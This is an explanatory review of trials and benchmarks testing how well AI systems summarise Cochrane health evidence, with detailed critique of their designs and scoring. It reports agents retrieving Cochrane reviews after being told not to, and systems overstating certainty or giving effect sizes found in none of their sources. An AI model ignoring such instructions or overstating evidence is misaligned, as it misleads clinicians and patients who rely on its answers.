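HIET-1 was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one option is worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits a new method that would be worth using even if it were only as good as the old one. An ordinary trial that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two options are equally good, because it may have been too small to detect a real difference.

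Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about each summary. The team set the margin at 10 percentage points, or one question. People who read the AI-assisted summaries scored 88.9% on average, and people who read the published human-written ones scored 89.0%. The difference (AI-assisted minus human-written) was −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 2.0.

The lower end of the interval is the worst plausible result for the AI-assisted summaries, so the test is:

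non-inferior if the lower end of the interval is above −10

Since −1.9 is well above −10, the AI-assisted summaries passed easily. They would have passed even with a margin of 2 points.

Devane and colleagues apply the rule to the upper end of the interval instead, and conclude that the summaries are non-inferior because 2.0 is below +10. This is a mistake when higher scores are better. If readers of the AI-assisted summaries had scored 30 points lower, with an interval from −33 to −27, the summaries would still have passed, because −27 is below +10. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion here, since the summaries pass either way.

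Careless participants make it easier to pass a non-inferiority test, because people who click at random score about the same whatever they read. The protocol excluded anyone who failed an attention check, finished in under ten minutes or gave the same answer throughout. The main analysis covered 453 of the 465 participants.

The test may also have been too easy to separate a good summary from a mediocre one. The team had expected scores of about 80%, but both groups scored nearly 90%. Some questions were about the health condition itself, which readers may have already known about. The trial had no comparison group that read the technical abstract or nothing at all, so it can't show how much a bad summary would have lowered the score. Many people took part, but they read only three pairs of summaries, and the team acknowledged in the protocol that the result may not hold for other topics.

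### Readability, trust and authorship

The AI-assisted summaries were not shown to be non-inferior to the published ones on readability. The main measure was the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the US school grade a reader needs. The AI-assisted summaries averaged grade 8.20, slightly easier than the published ones at 8.38, but the confidence interval for the difference extended to 1.72 grades harder, beyond the non-inferiority margin of 1 grade.

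The difference in reading grade was not significant (p = 0.722), but the data could not rule out a difference of more than a grade and a half, so the result is not evidence that the summaries were equally readable. It also does not show that the AI-assisted summaries were harder to read. The formula scores texts without testing readers, and with three texts in each group the estimate was bound to be imprecise.

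The AI-assisted summaries did clearly better on another formula, Flesch Reading Ease, scoring 63 against 50 (higher is easier). Both formulas use only sentence length and syllables per word, but Flesch Reading Ease gives more weight to syllables, so the AI-assisted summaries probably had shorter words and longer sentences.

Participants trusted the two versions about equally. They rated their agreement with five statements, including one about using the information to make health decisions. The average rating was 3.98 out of 5 for the AI-assisted summaries and 3.91 for the published ones. The interval for the difference was −0.043 to 0.179, well within the margin of half a point.

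They also couldn't tell which summaries were AI-assisted and which were human-written. They attributed 56.3% of the AI-assisted summaries and 55.4% of the human-written ones to AI with human review.

Two experts were to compare each summary with the full review, looking for errors, omissions and misleading statements. All the summaries in both groups met the team's standards for quality and safety. This is weak evidence about the method because only three summaries were AI-assisted. A method that produced a faulty summary one time in three would still produce three good ones in a row about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔).

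### Whether the questions tested certainty

One of the ten questions tested whether participants understood the strength or certainty of the evidence, and another covered the main limitations, according to Devane and colleagues' protocol. The other eight covered the condition, the importance of the review, its aim and methods, the benefits, the harms, the amount of evidence and how current it was.

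An average over ten questions can hide a large difference on one of them. If the two groups did equally well on nine questions but readers of the AI-assisted summaries did 19 points worse on the certainty question, their overall score would be only 1.9 points lower, which is still within the confidence interval. Even if every reader of the published summaries had answered the certainty question correctly and every reader of the AI-assisted ones had got it wrong, the overall score would have been 10 points lower, which is no more than the margin.

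It made sense for the questions to cover the whole summary because the team wanted to know whether people understood it in general, but the overall score can't show that people understood certainty equally well. A question about certainty may also miss overstatement, because a reader could find the answer in the limitations section even if the key message wrongly said "reduces".

In the final review before the trial, experts also checked how each summary presented uncertainty and limitations. If participants understood how certain the evidence was, that may be due as much to the experts as to ChatGPT.

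### A Danish trial of unedited summaries

In a smaller trial in Copenhagen, *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o's uncorrected summaries. They took the 18 most recent Cochrane reviews of treatments as of 2 December 2024, apart from two they had used to develop the prompt. They gave ChatGPT-4o each abstract with a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance and kept its first answer. They then put the AI's summaries and the published ones into the same format so that assessors could not tell them apart by layout.

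Eleven lay people and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. Two lay people and both editors assessed each of the 36 summaries. The main results were:

| | ChatGPT-4o | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| How well it informs the reader (median, out of 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Ease of reading (median, out of 10) | 10 | 8 |
| Level of detail (median, out of 10) | 9 | 8 |
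| Good enough to publish with the review | 64% | 36% |
| Cochrane checklist (median, out of 10) | 9 | 8 |
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
| Describes the limitations sufficiently | 64% | 36% |

The trial's closest measure of certainty was the item on limitations. ChatGPT did better than the human authors on this item, but its summaries still fell short in about a third of assessments, perhaps because it had seen only the abstracts.

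Assessors recognised ChatGPT's summaries 20% of the time. They attributed 57% of these summaries to people, compared with 38% of the summaries that people wrote. In HIET-1, however, readers thought that most of the summaries involved AI, regardless of who had written them. People's expectations seem to influence these guesses more than the text does.

The trial shows that ChatGPT's unedited summaries can make a good impression, but its design favoured ChatGPT in several ways. The two Cochrane assessors, who provided half of the ratings and all of the checklist scores, did not know who had written each summary, but they were not independent because they were co-authors of the study. The lay assessors came from the researchers' personal networks and social media. ChatGPT's prompt and the checklist were both based on the same Cochrane guidance, so ChatGPT in effect had the scoring criteria when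 it wrote the summaries. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge that the human authors may not have followed that guidance, and earlier audits found that many authors did not.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears from the small p-values. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 1 point but reported only medians and p-values, with no confidence interval to compare with the margin. They used tests that assume independent ratings, although two people supplied half of the ratings.

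None of the ten checklist items was about factual accuracy. The researchers say that some early prompts led ChatGPT to invent or omit content or change its meaning, and that the final prompt consistently avoided this. That was their impression while developing the prompt, and the trial didn't measure it. A summary with a wrong number or a missing "may" could have scored 10 out of 10 for readability, and the assessors could still have judged it good enough to publish.

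### Why ratings and understanding can differ

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) both collected ratings and tested comprehension in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* They took 50 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with a human-written plain language summary, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract. Four prompts each asked GPT-4 to emphasize a different quality, such as simplicity or faithfulness to the source. A fifth asked for all four qualities, and a sixth set no particular aim.

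The team recruited 150 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions on the study's purpose, methods and main results, and rated how easy and well organised the summary was. They then wrote down what they remembered. Finally, they compared the summary with the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful the summary was and whether it gave enough background.

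Readability formulas scored all six GPT-4 versions as easier to read than the human summaries. Readers rated none of the six significantly higher than the human summaries, and they rated only one significantly lower, on background information. But readers of the human summaries answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly. Differences in recall were not significant, so Guo and colleagues go beyond their results when they say in their discussion that recall was also better with the human summaries.

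In the same study, people who gave a summary higher ratings also tended to answer more questions correctly, but the relationship was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in a rating went with a rise of only about 4 or 5 percentage points in the share of correct answers. One set of summaries can therefore be harder to understand than another without getting noticeably lower ratings.

Readers might also miss the problem because each person saw only one version of a summary, so they could not notice that another version explained the main result better. A fluent paragraph may feel clear even to readers who have missed the point, and they can't mark it down for a misunderstanding they are unaware of. When prompted to concentrate on simplicity, GPT-4 wrote the summaries that received the lowest scores for simplicity, so it was not a good judge of this either.

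Two features of the study make its comprehension result less certain. First, another AI model, Llama 3, wrote the questions, and people checked them. The description of the method doesn't make clear which texts Llama 3 worked from. If it used the human summaries, they were bound to contain the answers, while GPT-4's might have left some out. Second, the human summaries were the shortest, which may have made the answers easier to find.

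Many participants may not have been paying attention. Only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses passed stricter checks, which required a correct answer to an attention question and a completion time in the middle half of the range. The main comparison used all 1,346 responses, but the researchers report the same overall pattern in the stricter set. People who called themselves experts on a topic did worst on the multiple-choice questions.

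The three reader studies differ in so many ways that their results do not contradict one another:

| | HIET-1 | Danish trial | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 Cochrane reviews | 18 Cochrane abstracts | 50 journal abstracts |
| AI text | ChatGPT drafts, checked and corrected | ChatGPT-4o, first answer | GPT-4 |
| People in the analysis | 453 | 13 | 150 |
| Comprehension questions per summary | 10 | None | 3 |
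| Ratings of the AI text | Similar trust | Higher | Similar |
| Understanding of the AI text | No worse | Not tested | Worse |

The higher ratings in the Danish trial do not establish whether readers' understanding was better, equal or worse. The disagreement is between HIET-1 and Guo and colleagues, and the human editing in HIET-1 may explain it. But HIET-1 also used a more detailed prompt and a standard template, and gave the model more than an abstract. A trial comparing unedited drafts, corrected drafts and human summaries of the same reviews could show how much of the difference comes from the editing.

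### HIET-2 and other trials under way

The Galway team's next trial, HIET-2, tests podcasts. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Helping people understand health research* (2025), lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The entry was last edited in February 2026 and gives that April as the expected end date. As in HIET-1, people check and revise the AI's work. A language model drafts the scripts from Cochrane plain language summaries, experts and a member of the public review them, and synthetic voices read them out. Listeners answer ten questions about each podcast, again with a margin of one question.

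When the team registered the trial in September 2025, it planned to compare the AI podcasts with Cochrane's written summaries in 454 participants, according to the original ISRCTN entry. A difference in scores could then have come from the use of AI or from listening instead of reading. The team has since replaced the written summaries with podcasts scripted by a science communicator and recorded by human narrators, which makes the trial a fairer test of the AI. However, the entry dates the first enrolment to June 2025, before the change, and it is unclear from the entry whether anyone took part under the original plan.

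HIET-2 also states the non-inferiority rule correctly, using the lower end of the confidence interval. But the podcast scripts use only the plain language summaries, so if a summary omits the reasons the evidence is uncertain, both versions of the podcast will lack them too.

*Effectiveness of Original vs. AI-Generated Plain Language Summaries of Systematic Reviews* is a University of Split trial on non-metastatic breast cancer. Its registration lists it as enrolling by invitation.

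## Accuracy and completeness against Cochrane conclusions: SciConBench

In the reader trials, researchers gave the AI a review or abstract to rewrite. Clinicians who ask a chatbot a question seldom attach a review, so the system has to find the evidence and reach a conclusion itself. Researchers can test this by asking the system a question that a Cochrane review has already answered and comparing the two conclusions.

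In June 2026, a team led from Princeton University released SciConBench, a test of this kind with more than 9,000 questions. When the systems couldn't look up the review, the best score in the original experiment was 0.337 out of 1, and a newer model has since reached 0.411. These scores are low, but some of the shortfall comes from true statements that aren't in the review.

### MedEvidence, an earlier and simpler test

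*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 language models the studies used in 100 Cochrane reviews from 2014 to 2024, so the models did not have to search for evidence. Annotators turned the reviewers' findings into 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher or lower with one treatment than with another. The models chose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

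DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. In the version published in 2026, Polzak and colleagues also tested clinicians who had limited time. The best clinician beat every model but scored below 75%. That score is a more realistic standard than 100%, because it shows how often a trained person in a hurry departs from Cochrane's answer.

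One question was whether people whose hearts have stopped are more likely to survive if bystanders give continuous chest compressions than if they pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". The reviewers pooled the trials, got a risk ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), and concluded that survival was higher with continuous compressions. The model had in effect counted how many trials had significant results, a mistake that meta-analysis is meant to prevent.

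Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". One question asked about an inflammatory reaction that can follow early HIV treatment. The model answered that the risk was "higher", as one of the two studies had found a significantly higher risk. The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few events and the diagnosis was subjective, made by doctors who knew which group each patient was in. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the problem. Extra training on medical text usually made models less accurate.

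The test may exaggerate this weakness. For 215 of the 329 studies, the models had only the abstract. The annotators checked that the studies gave enough numbers to answer each question, but reviewers often call an effect uncertain because of flaws that don't appear in an abstract. The five answers don't include the size of an effect or words such as "probably", so a model could score full marks and still overstate what it found. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 are also old models by now.

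### How SciConBench hides the review

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had AI systems search for evidence themselves and write a full paragraph instead of giving a label. A language model turned the stated objective of each Cochrane review into a question, and the conclusions in the review's abstract served as the reference answer. One question is about the benefits and risks of medical treatment before surgery for uterine fibroids. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92% faithful to the review's objective. A faulty question, about stem cell injections for arthritic knees, also covered how a regularly updated review could keep the evidence current.

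A system that can search the web may score well simply by finding the Cochrane review and copying its conclusion. *AI Research Assistants and Cochrane Reviews* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a study in which two researchers put questions from recent Cochrane reviews of exercise to four AI research assistants and to Copilot. They planned to code each conclusion as agreeing with the review, disagreeing or unclear. The abstract describes no step to keep the tools from accessing the reviews, so agreement might only mean that a tool had found the review. The researchers were still analysing the data and reported no results.

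Jung and colleagues guard against copying with a clean-room test, in which the AI can't see the review that holds the reference answer. The AI can search Google, look up papers and open web pages, but only through the team's software, which filters out the target review and pages that reveal its conclusion. The paper search returns only papers older than the review. When the team checked the filter, it caught every copy of the target reviews and 97% of everything it should have blocked. About 7% of what it blocked was harmless. News stories that paraphrase a review without naming it can still get through.

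Because a model might also remember a review from its training, *SciConBench* used only the 268 Cochrane reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the original models. The questions still aren't entirely new to the models, because the trials are older than the reviews and an earlier version of a review may have reached the same conclusion, as with 18 of the 65 questions in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026).

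### Factual precision, factual recall and F1

To score an answer, a language model first splits it into single facts that make sense on their own. For example, "Drug A may reduce hospital admissions and probably causes dizziness" would become two facts. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) then compares each fact with the review's abstract and plain language summary and labels it supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the text neither confirms nor contradicts the fact.

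Factual precision measures accuracy. It is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, reduced for contradictions:

factual precision = (supported facts / all facts in the answer) × (1 − contradicted facts / all facts in the answer)

Factual recall measures completeness. The software splits the reviewers' conclusion into facts too, and the judge checks which of them the answer covers:

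factual recall = reference facts covered / all reference facts

F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an AI answers a question about a hypothetical drug, A, and its answer can be split into 10 facts. The review supports 6, contradicts 1 and doesn't mention the other 3. The reviewers' conclusion contains 8 facts, and the answer covers 4 of them.

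- precision: 6/10 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- recall: 4/8 = 0.50
- F1: 2 × 0.54 × 0.50 / (0.54 + 0.50) = 0.52

If the contradicted fact had only been unsupported, precision would have been 0.60, so the contradiction lowered it by a further 0.06. Every fact has equal weight, so the penalty would have been the same whether the AI had got the main result backwards or made a small mistake about a side effect. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether an error would change a clinical decision.

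The team calculates F1 for each question and then averages the scores, so a system's F1 is usually lower than an F1 calculated from its average precision and average recall.

### Scores with and without access to the review

Jung and colleagues tested three general models, which were among the leading ones in late 2025, and five systems that always search the web. Four of the five are deep research agents, which run many searches before writing an answer. The table gives the average F1:

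| System | No search | Search, review available | Search, review hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| Perplexity sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Perplexity sonar-deep-research | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
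| OpenAI o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

Every system scored lower with the review hidden, with drops ranging from 0.020 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.172 for sonar-reasoning-pro. The best system, o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337, so about a third of its score depended on material that the clean-room filter removed. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the systems' apparent skill at weighing evidence is skill at finding the answer.

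For six models, searching did little to improve scores when the Cochrane review was hidden (the clean-room condition). GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without searching, almost as high as the best clean-room score, and did slightly worse in the clean-room condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 from searching when the review was available and almost nothing when it was hidden. Four newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, showed the same pattern, with clean-room scores within 0.022 of their no-search scores.

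Some of the fall may have other causes, because the filter also removed a little harmless material, and for sonar-deep-research the team blocked both of Cochrane's websites, which also hold reviews on related questions. But the middle column may understate how much access to the review can help, because the team told nearly all the systems not to use Cochrane reviews, even when the review was available. Jung and colleagues saw agents retrieve them anyway.

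The clean-room score is the more relevant one for questions that no current review answers, where a clinician has most to gain from a system that can weigh trials itself. When a recent Cochrane review exists, a clinician would want the system to find and report it, and a score obtained with the review hidden is weak evidence of how well the system does that.

### Newer models

According to the project's public dashboard, Princeton University's *SciConBench* (2026), software adds newly published reviews to the benchmark each month and replaces outdated ones. The team also tests the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories, always with the review hidden from the model.

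In the September 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 (0.411), with a precision of 0.440 and a recall of 0.450. The other six models scored between 0.299 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 0.324, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264), which is typical of systems that write long answers. In the original experiment, longer answers covered more of the reference but also made more claims that the review didn't support.

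GPT-6.1 Sol is probably better at this task than any system in the original experiment, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The September round used 185 reviews from July 2025 onwards instead of the original 268, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. The dashboard's fixed core set of reviews should make later comparisons fairer.

### How often answers contradicted the review

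Between 44.8% and 84.0% of answers in the original experiment contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review, depending on the system and whether it had access to the review. This rate depends heavily on how much a system writes. GPT-5.1 with access to the review had the highest rate, 84.0%, and averaged 54 facts per answer, while DR Tulu without access had the lowest, 44.8%, and averaged 16. However, a smaller share of GPT-5.1's facts contradicted the review, 4.3% compared with 5.3% for DR Tulu.

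The rate per fact is therefore better for comparing systems, and it ranged from 3.6% to 8.4%. For o3-deep-research, it rose from 3.6% to 6.3% when the team hid the review. Longer answers can't explain that increase, because the agent's answers became slightly shorter.

Jung and colleagues read 30 answers to see what had gone wrong. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure, helps prevent cardiovascular disease. The Cochrane reviewers had found the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and rated the evidence as low to very low certainty.

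Another of their examples is less clear-cut. On surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials, including STICH and STICH II, had found no significant improvement with early open surgery. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues class this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. But the AI's sentence is only about early open surgery, and the two trials it names did find no significant benefit. The sentence is flawed because it covers only part of the question and could lead readers to take "no significant improvement" to mean "doesn't work".

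The team also examined 20 logs of what the systems had done at each step. Problems with retrieving or choosing sources appeared in 6 logs, and problems with drawing the conclusion appeared in 18. Finding the right review wasn't enough to ensure an accurate conclusion, because some systems that had the Cochrane review still turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that the treatment worked. Others gave precise effect sizes that were in none of their sources. Twenty logs are too few for reliable percentages.

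### OpenEvidence and Google's AI answers

The team put the same 268 questions to three products already in use: OpenEvidence, Google AI Overview (the summary above the search results) and Google AI Mode (a chat version of the search engine). The products searched as they normally do, with no sources hidden from them.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Facts that contradict the review | Answers with at least one contradiction |
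|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence was clearly the best of the three. Its F1 was close to the 0.508 that o3-deep-research reached with the review available, but it isn't comparable with the clean-room scores because OpenEvidence could find the review. It had the lowest rate of contradictions per fact of any system, but it left out almost half of the facts in the reviewers' conclusions.

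Jung and colleagues argue that these three products failed because of poor synthesis, not missing information, since the reviews were online. Online availability doesn't establish this, because a product may have missed a review or found only its abstract. The logs make poor synthesis a plausible explanation, but they came from the benchmark systems, not from these products.

The prompt also asked for a single paragraph on the strengths, limitations and contradictions of the evidence. Doctors ask shorter and messier questions, often about a particular patient, and the clinicians who rate OpenEvidence in blinded comparisons judge more than how closely its answers match one review. The audit is best read as a test of how well these products report the conclusions of a recent systematic review when the question is clear and matches the review.

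### True statements that count as unsupported

A true fact can still lower an AI's precision. If an answer correctly states how a drug works, or cites a sound trial that the reviewers excluded because the patients were too young, the judge should label those facts unsupported. The judge receives only the abstract and the plain language summary, so results that appear only in the full review can also count as unsupported. The prompt makes such cases more likely because it instructs systems to describe conflicts between sources and suggest further research.

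How unsupported facts are counted has a large effect on the score. When o3-deep-research worked with the review hidden, the judge labelled 45.0% of its facts supported, 48.7% unsupported and 6.3% contradicted. The formula gives a precision of 0.42 when all these facts are pooled. If every unsupported fact were true and counted as correct, precision would be 0.88. The proper figure lies between the two, but the team didn't check how many of the unsupported facts were true.

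Recall doesn't have this problem because extra facts can't lower it, so the low recall scores are stronger evidence that the answers are deficient. With the review hidden, o3-deep-research covered 31.5% of the reference facts. True statements from elsewhere don't make up for omitting what the reviewers considered most important.

But recall can be low even for a sensible answer, because a question about "benefits and risks" doesn't specify which outcomes the reviewers included in their conclusion. The judge's instructions also require the answer to match the certainty of the reference fact, so if the reviewers wrote "probably reduces" and the AI wrote "reduces", the fact should count as missing. This penalty is reasonable, but it means that low recall can reflect either omission or overstatement, whereas *EvidenceAgentBench* scores certainty wording separately.

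### How well the doctors and the LLM judge agreed

The labels are partly a matter of opinion. Two doctors independently labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, and a third settled their disagreements. The two gave the same label 69% of the time on precision (kappa 0.52) and 83% of the time on recall (kappa 0.66), which needs only a yes or no. In one case, the reference said that rehabilitation beyond the usual amount may help people after a stroke, and the AI had written that higher doses of therapy generally give better results in the later stages of recovery. Only one of the two doctors thought this covered the point.

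Jung and colleagues' main defence is that their judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, agrees with the doctors about as well as the doctors agree with each other. Its average kappa with each doctor was 0.51 for precision and 0.70 for recall. It matched the final labels 83% of the time on precision and 90% on recall. It is also much faster, taking about two seconds per fact compared with a doctor's six minutes. At six minutes each, a doctor would need more than 1,400 hours to check the 14,378 facts that GPT-5.1 produced in a single condition.

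This is a good argument for using the judge in place of a doctor. It doesn't resolve the objection about true statements, because the doctors used much the same definition of "unsupported" as the judge. The doctors and the judge could agree perfectly that a fact isn't in the review without considering whether it is true.

The judge's accuracy on precision is also probably a little lower than 83%. The team tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each task and kept the one that best matched the doctors' labels. The highest score from so many attempts is usually partly due to luck. Changing only the setting that controls randomness reduced accuracy to 78% or 79%.

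Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of facts, but consistent ones don't. The judge sometimes interprets wording too literally. It rejected a statement about antibiotics for "acute rhinosinusitis" because the review referred to the common cold and "acute purulent rhinitis", although both doctors accepted the statement. This would lower the scores of systems that use different medical terms from the reviewers. The judge may also miss contradictions. The doctors labelled 15% of their facts contradicted, compared with the judge's 3% to 8% in the full experiment, though the doctors' facts came from only 13 answers. The doctors were told to count overstatement as a contradiction, but the abridged version of the judge's instructions doesn't mention this.

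To show that high scores are possible, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions for 100 reviews as if an AI had written them. These scored 0.95, which confirms that splitting and judging the facts lowers the score little when an answer matches the reference. But 0.95 is too high a target for anyone writing independently, because the reviewers' conclusions use the reviewers' wording and contain nothing from outside the review. An independent answer can lose points when its wording is read too literally or when it includes true facts that the review doesn't support.

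A fairer ceiling would be the score of a second team of experts who answered the same questions without seeing the review. Jung and colleagues have no such figure, because a Cochrane review can take more than two years to produce. It would probably be well below 0.95, judging by the results of the clinicians in MedEvidence, who had the right studies and only five answers to choose from. The best current models would still score some way below it unless it were close to 0.4.

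## Whether the wording matches the certainty: EvidenceAgentBench

Abdurrahman Gumus of Isparta University of Applied Sciences in Türkiye released *EvidenceAgentBench* in November 2026. Unlike SciConBench's recall score, it distinguishes overstated effects from omitted ones. The four AI agents Gumus tested nearly always named a certainty level close to the review's. But in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent, their wording of the effect didn't match the certainty, usually because they overstated the effect.

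### How the benchmark scores an answer

Gumus took 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews first published between July and October 2026. One question is whether psychiatric inpatients who smoke are more likely to have quit six months later if they get counselling, nicotine replacement and support after discharge. Low-certainty evidence from five studies with 1,611 people suggests that they may be (risk ratio 1.81, 95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.47).

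The agents are open-weight models that ran on a laptop. They search PubMed and Europe PMC, two databases of medical papers, and read abstracts. In the open condition, they can find the Cochrane review itself, and each agent answers every question three times. In the clean-room condition, the software hides the review and the rest of Cochrane's library and shows only papers from before the reviewers' search date. Each agent answers 40 of the questions once in this condition.

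An LLM judge that isn't one of the four agents then checks the answers, one criterion at a time:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the direction of the effect as the review does | +3 |
| Gives the estimate with its confidence interval | +2 |
| Names a certainty level within one step of the review's | +2 |
| Cites at least two relevant sources that the agent retrieved | +2 |
| Uses the certainty wording for the review's exact level | +1 |
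| Gives one of the review's reasons for lowering the certainty | +1 |
| Reports the harms, or else a second outcome, correctly | +1 |
| Cites a source that is fabricated or that the agent never retrieved | −6 |
| Cites an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Overclaims: certainty more than one step too high, or an effect presented as proven | −3 |
| Advises a particular patient, or strays outside the question | −3 |
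| Refuses to answer | −2 |

Some abstracts give no reason for lowering the certainty, or no second outcome, so the points available range from 10 to 12. The score is:

score = (points earned − penalty points) / points available, with a minimum of 0

On a 12-point question, three otherwise perfect answers would score as follows:

- loses only the wording point: 11/12 = 0.92
- loses the wording point and also gets the overclaiming penalty: (11 − 3)/12 = 0.67
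- cites one fabricated source: (12 − 6)/12 = 0.50

Gumus counts a score below 0.6 as a failure, so an answer can overclaim and still pass. An agent that lost the wording point on every question but did everything else perfectly would average at least 0.90, higher than any of the four agents scored. The average score is therefore a poor guide to overstatement, and the results for individual criteria are more useful. The criterion for the certainty level is also lenient. It accepts a level one step too high or too low, so an agent could gain points by always giving the same level.

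The largest penalty mostly caught typing errors. Software applies it when an answer cites an identifier that the agent didn't retrieve. Ten answers did this, and all ten failed. Eight of the identifiers were mistyped versions of ones the agent had retrieved, and only one looked invented.

### The right level with the wrong wording

When the agents could find the review, their average scores ranged from 0.839 to 0.895, too close for Gumus to rank them. They got the direction of the effect wrong in 3% to 7% of runs and the certainty level in 2% to 4%. They more often left out or misreported the estimate (13% to 17%) or the harms (11% to 21%). For every agent, the most common failure was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence.

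In 92% of the runs that lost the wording point, the agent had named an acceptable level of certainty. A typical faulty answer gave the certainty as low on one line and stated the effect as a fact on another. These failures were concentrated where the standard wording requires a "probably" or a "may":

| Certainty of the evidence | Runs that lost the wording point |
|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
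| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

Gumus calls this the agents' characteristic error, but the instructions may have encouraged it. They required a bottom line giving the direction of the effect, with four choices: higher, lower, little or no difference, or insufficient evidence to tell. They required the GRADE certainty separately, and didn't require the bottom line's wording to match it. An agent that just filled in this form would do well when certainty was high, because a plain statement is then correct, and when certainty was very low, because "insufficient evidence to tell" is close to the standard wording. It would do badly in between, which is the pattern in the table. Gumus didn't try a prompt that required matching wording, so it isn't clear how much of the problem would remain with one.

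Reading the Cochrane review helped a great deal but didn't prevent overstatement. The counts in *EvidenceAgentBench* allow a comparison of answers with and without it:

| | Answers | Worded too strongly | Worded too weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open condition, agent read the review | 639 | 114 (18%) | 9 (1%) |
| Open condition, agent didn't read it | 130 | 43 (33%) | 21 (16%) |
| Clean-room condition | 117 | 45 (38%) | 25 (21%) |

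The 18% is the most worrying figure, because these agents didn't have to judge the evidence. They read only the review's abstract, but Gumus also recorded each review's certainty from its abstract, so the agents had the information they needed to choose the right qualifier. The difference between the first two rows is harder to interpret, because reviews that are hard to find may also be hard to summarise, and Gumus did not randomly assign agents to read them.

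A missing "may" matters most to readers who read only the conclusion, but how much the standard words help lay readers is uncertain. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reports two randomised trials, in Norway and the United States, that presented evidence on whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching COVID. Participants who read a plain-language statement about the certainty of the evidence were more likely to recognise that not enough is known than those who did not (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 3.57). The whole benefit came from the American trial. The result for GRADE's wording was inconclusive (1.34, 0.79 to 2.28). An answer that includes every "may" could therefore still leave lay readers too confident.

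### Why clean-room failures mostly understated certainty

In the clean-room condition, average scores fell to between 0.320 and 0.570. Part of the fall came from unfinished runs rather than from how the agents judged evidence. In 43 of the 160 runs, the agent searched until it reached its 40-message limit and never submitted an answer. When Gumus doubled the limit and reran three agents on the 24 questions where this had happened, two agents improved by about 0.29. All three still scored well below their results in the open condition.

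Claude Opus 5.5 classified the faults in a sample of transcripts. Of the 17 failed clean-room answers in the sample, 10 gave a lower certainty than the review and 2 overclaimed. This seems to conflict with the table above, where clean-room answers were worded too strongly more often than too weakly.

The scoring explains most of the difference. Without the review, agents could almost never give the pooled estimate, which is worth 2 points. On a 12-point question, an answer that also stated the correct direction too strongly would lose 1 more point and pass with 9/12 (0.75). An answer that called the evidence insufficient when the reviewers had found an effect would lose the points for the estimate, direction and wording, and fail with 6/12 (0.50). Cautious answers therefore tended to fail and overconfident ones to pass. Overclaiming was the main fault in 7 of the 11 clean-room answers in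 the sample that passed.

One answer passed with a score of 0.75 even though it called the evidence high-certainty and stated that there was little or no difference. The reviewers had found the effect very uncertain. The answer later gave the certainty as low to very low, and the judge accepted that.

The understatement was often reasonable. In every answer that Claude classified as understating certainty, the agent had accurately reported the evidence it was allowed to see, and that evidence didn't support the reviewers' rating. A clinician would probably prefer such an answer to a confident guess, even though it scores lower.

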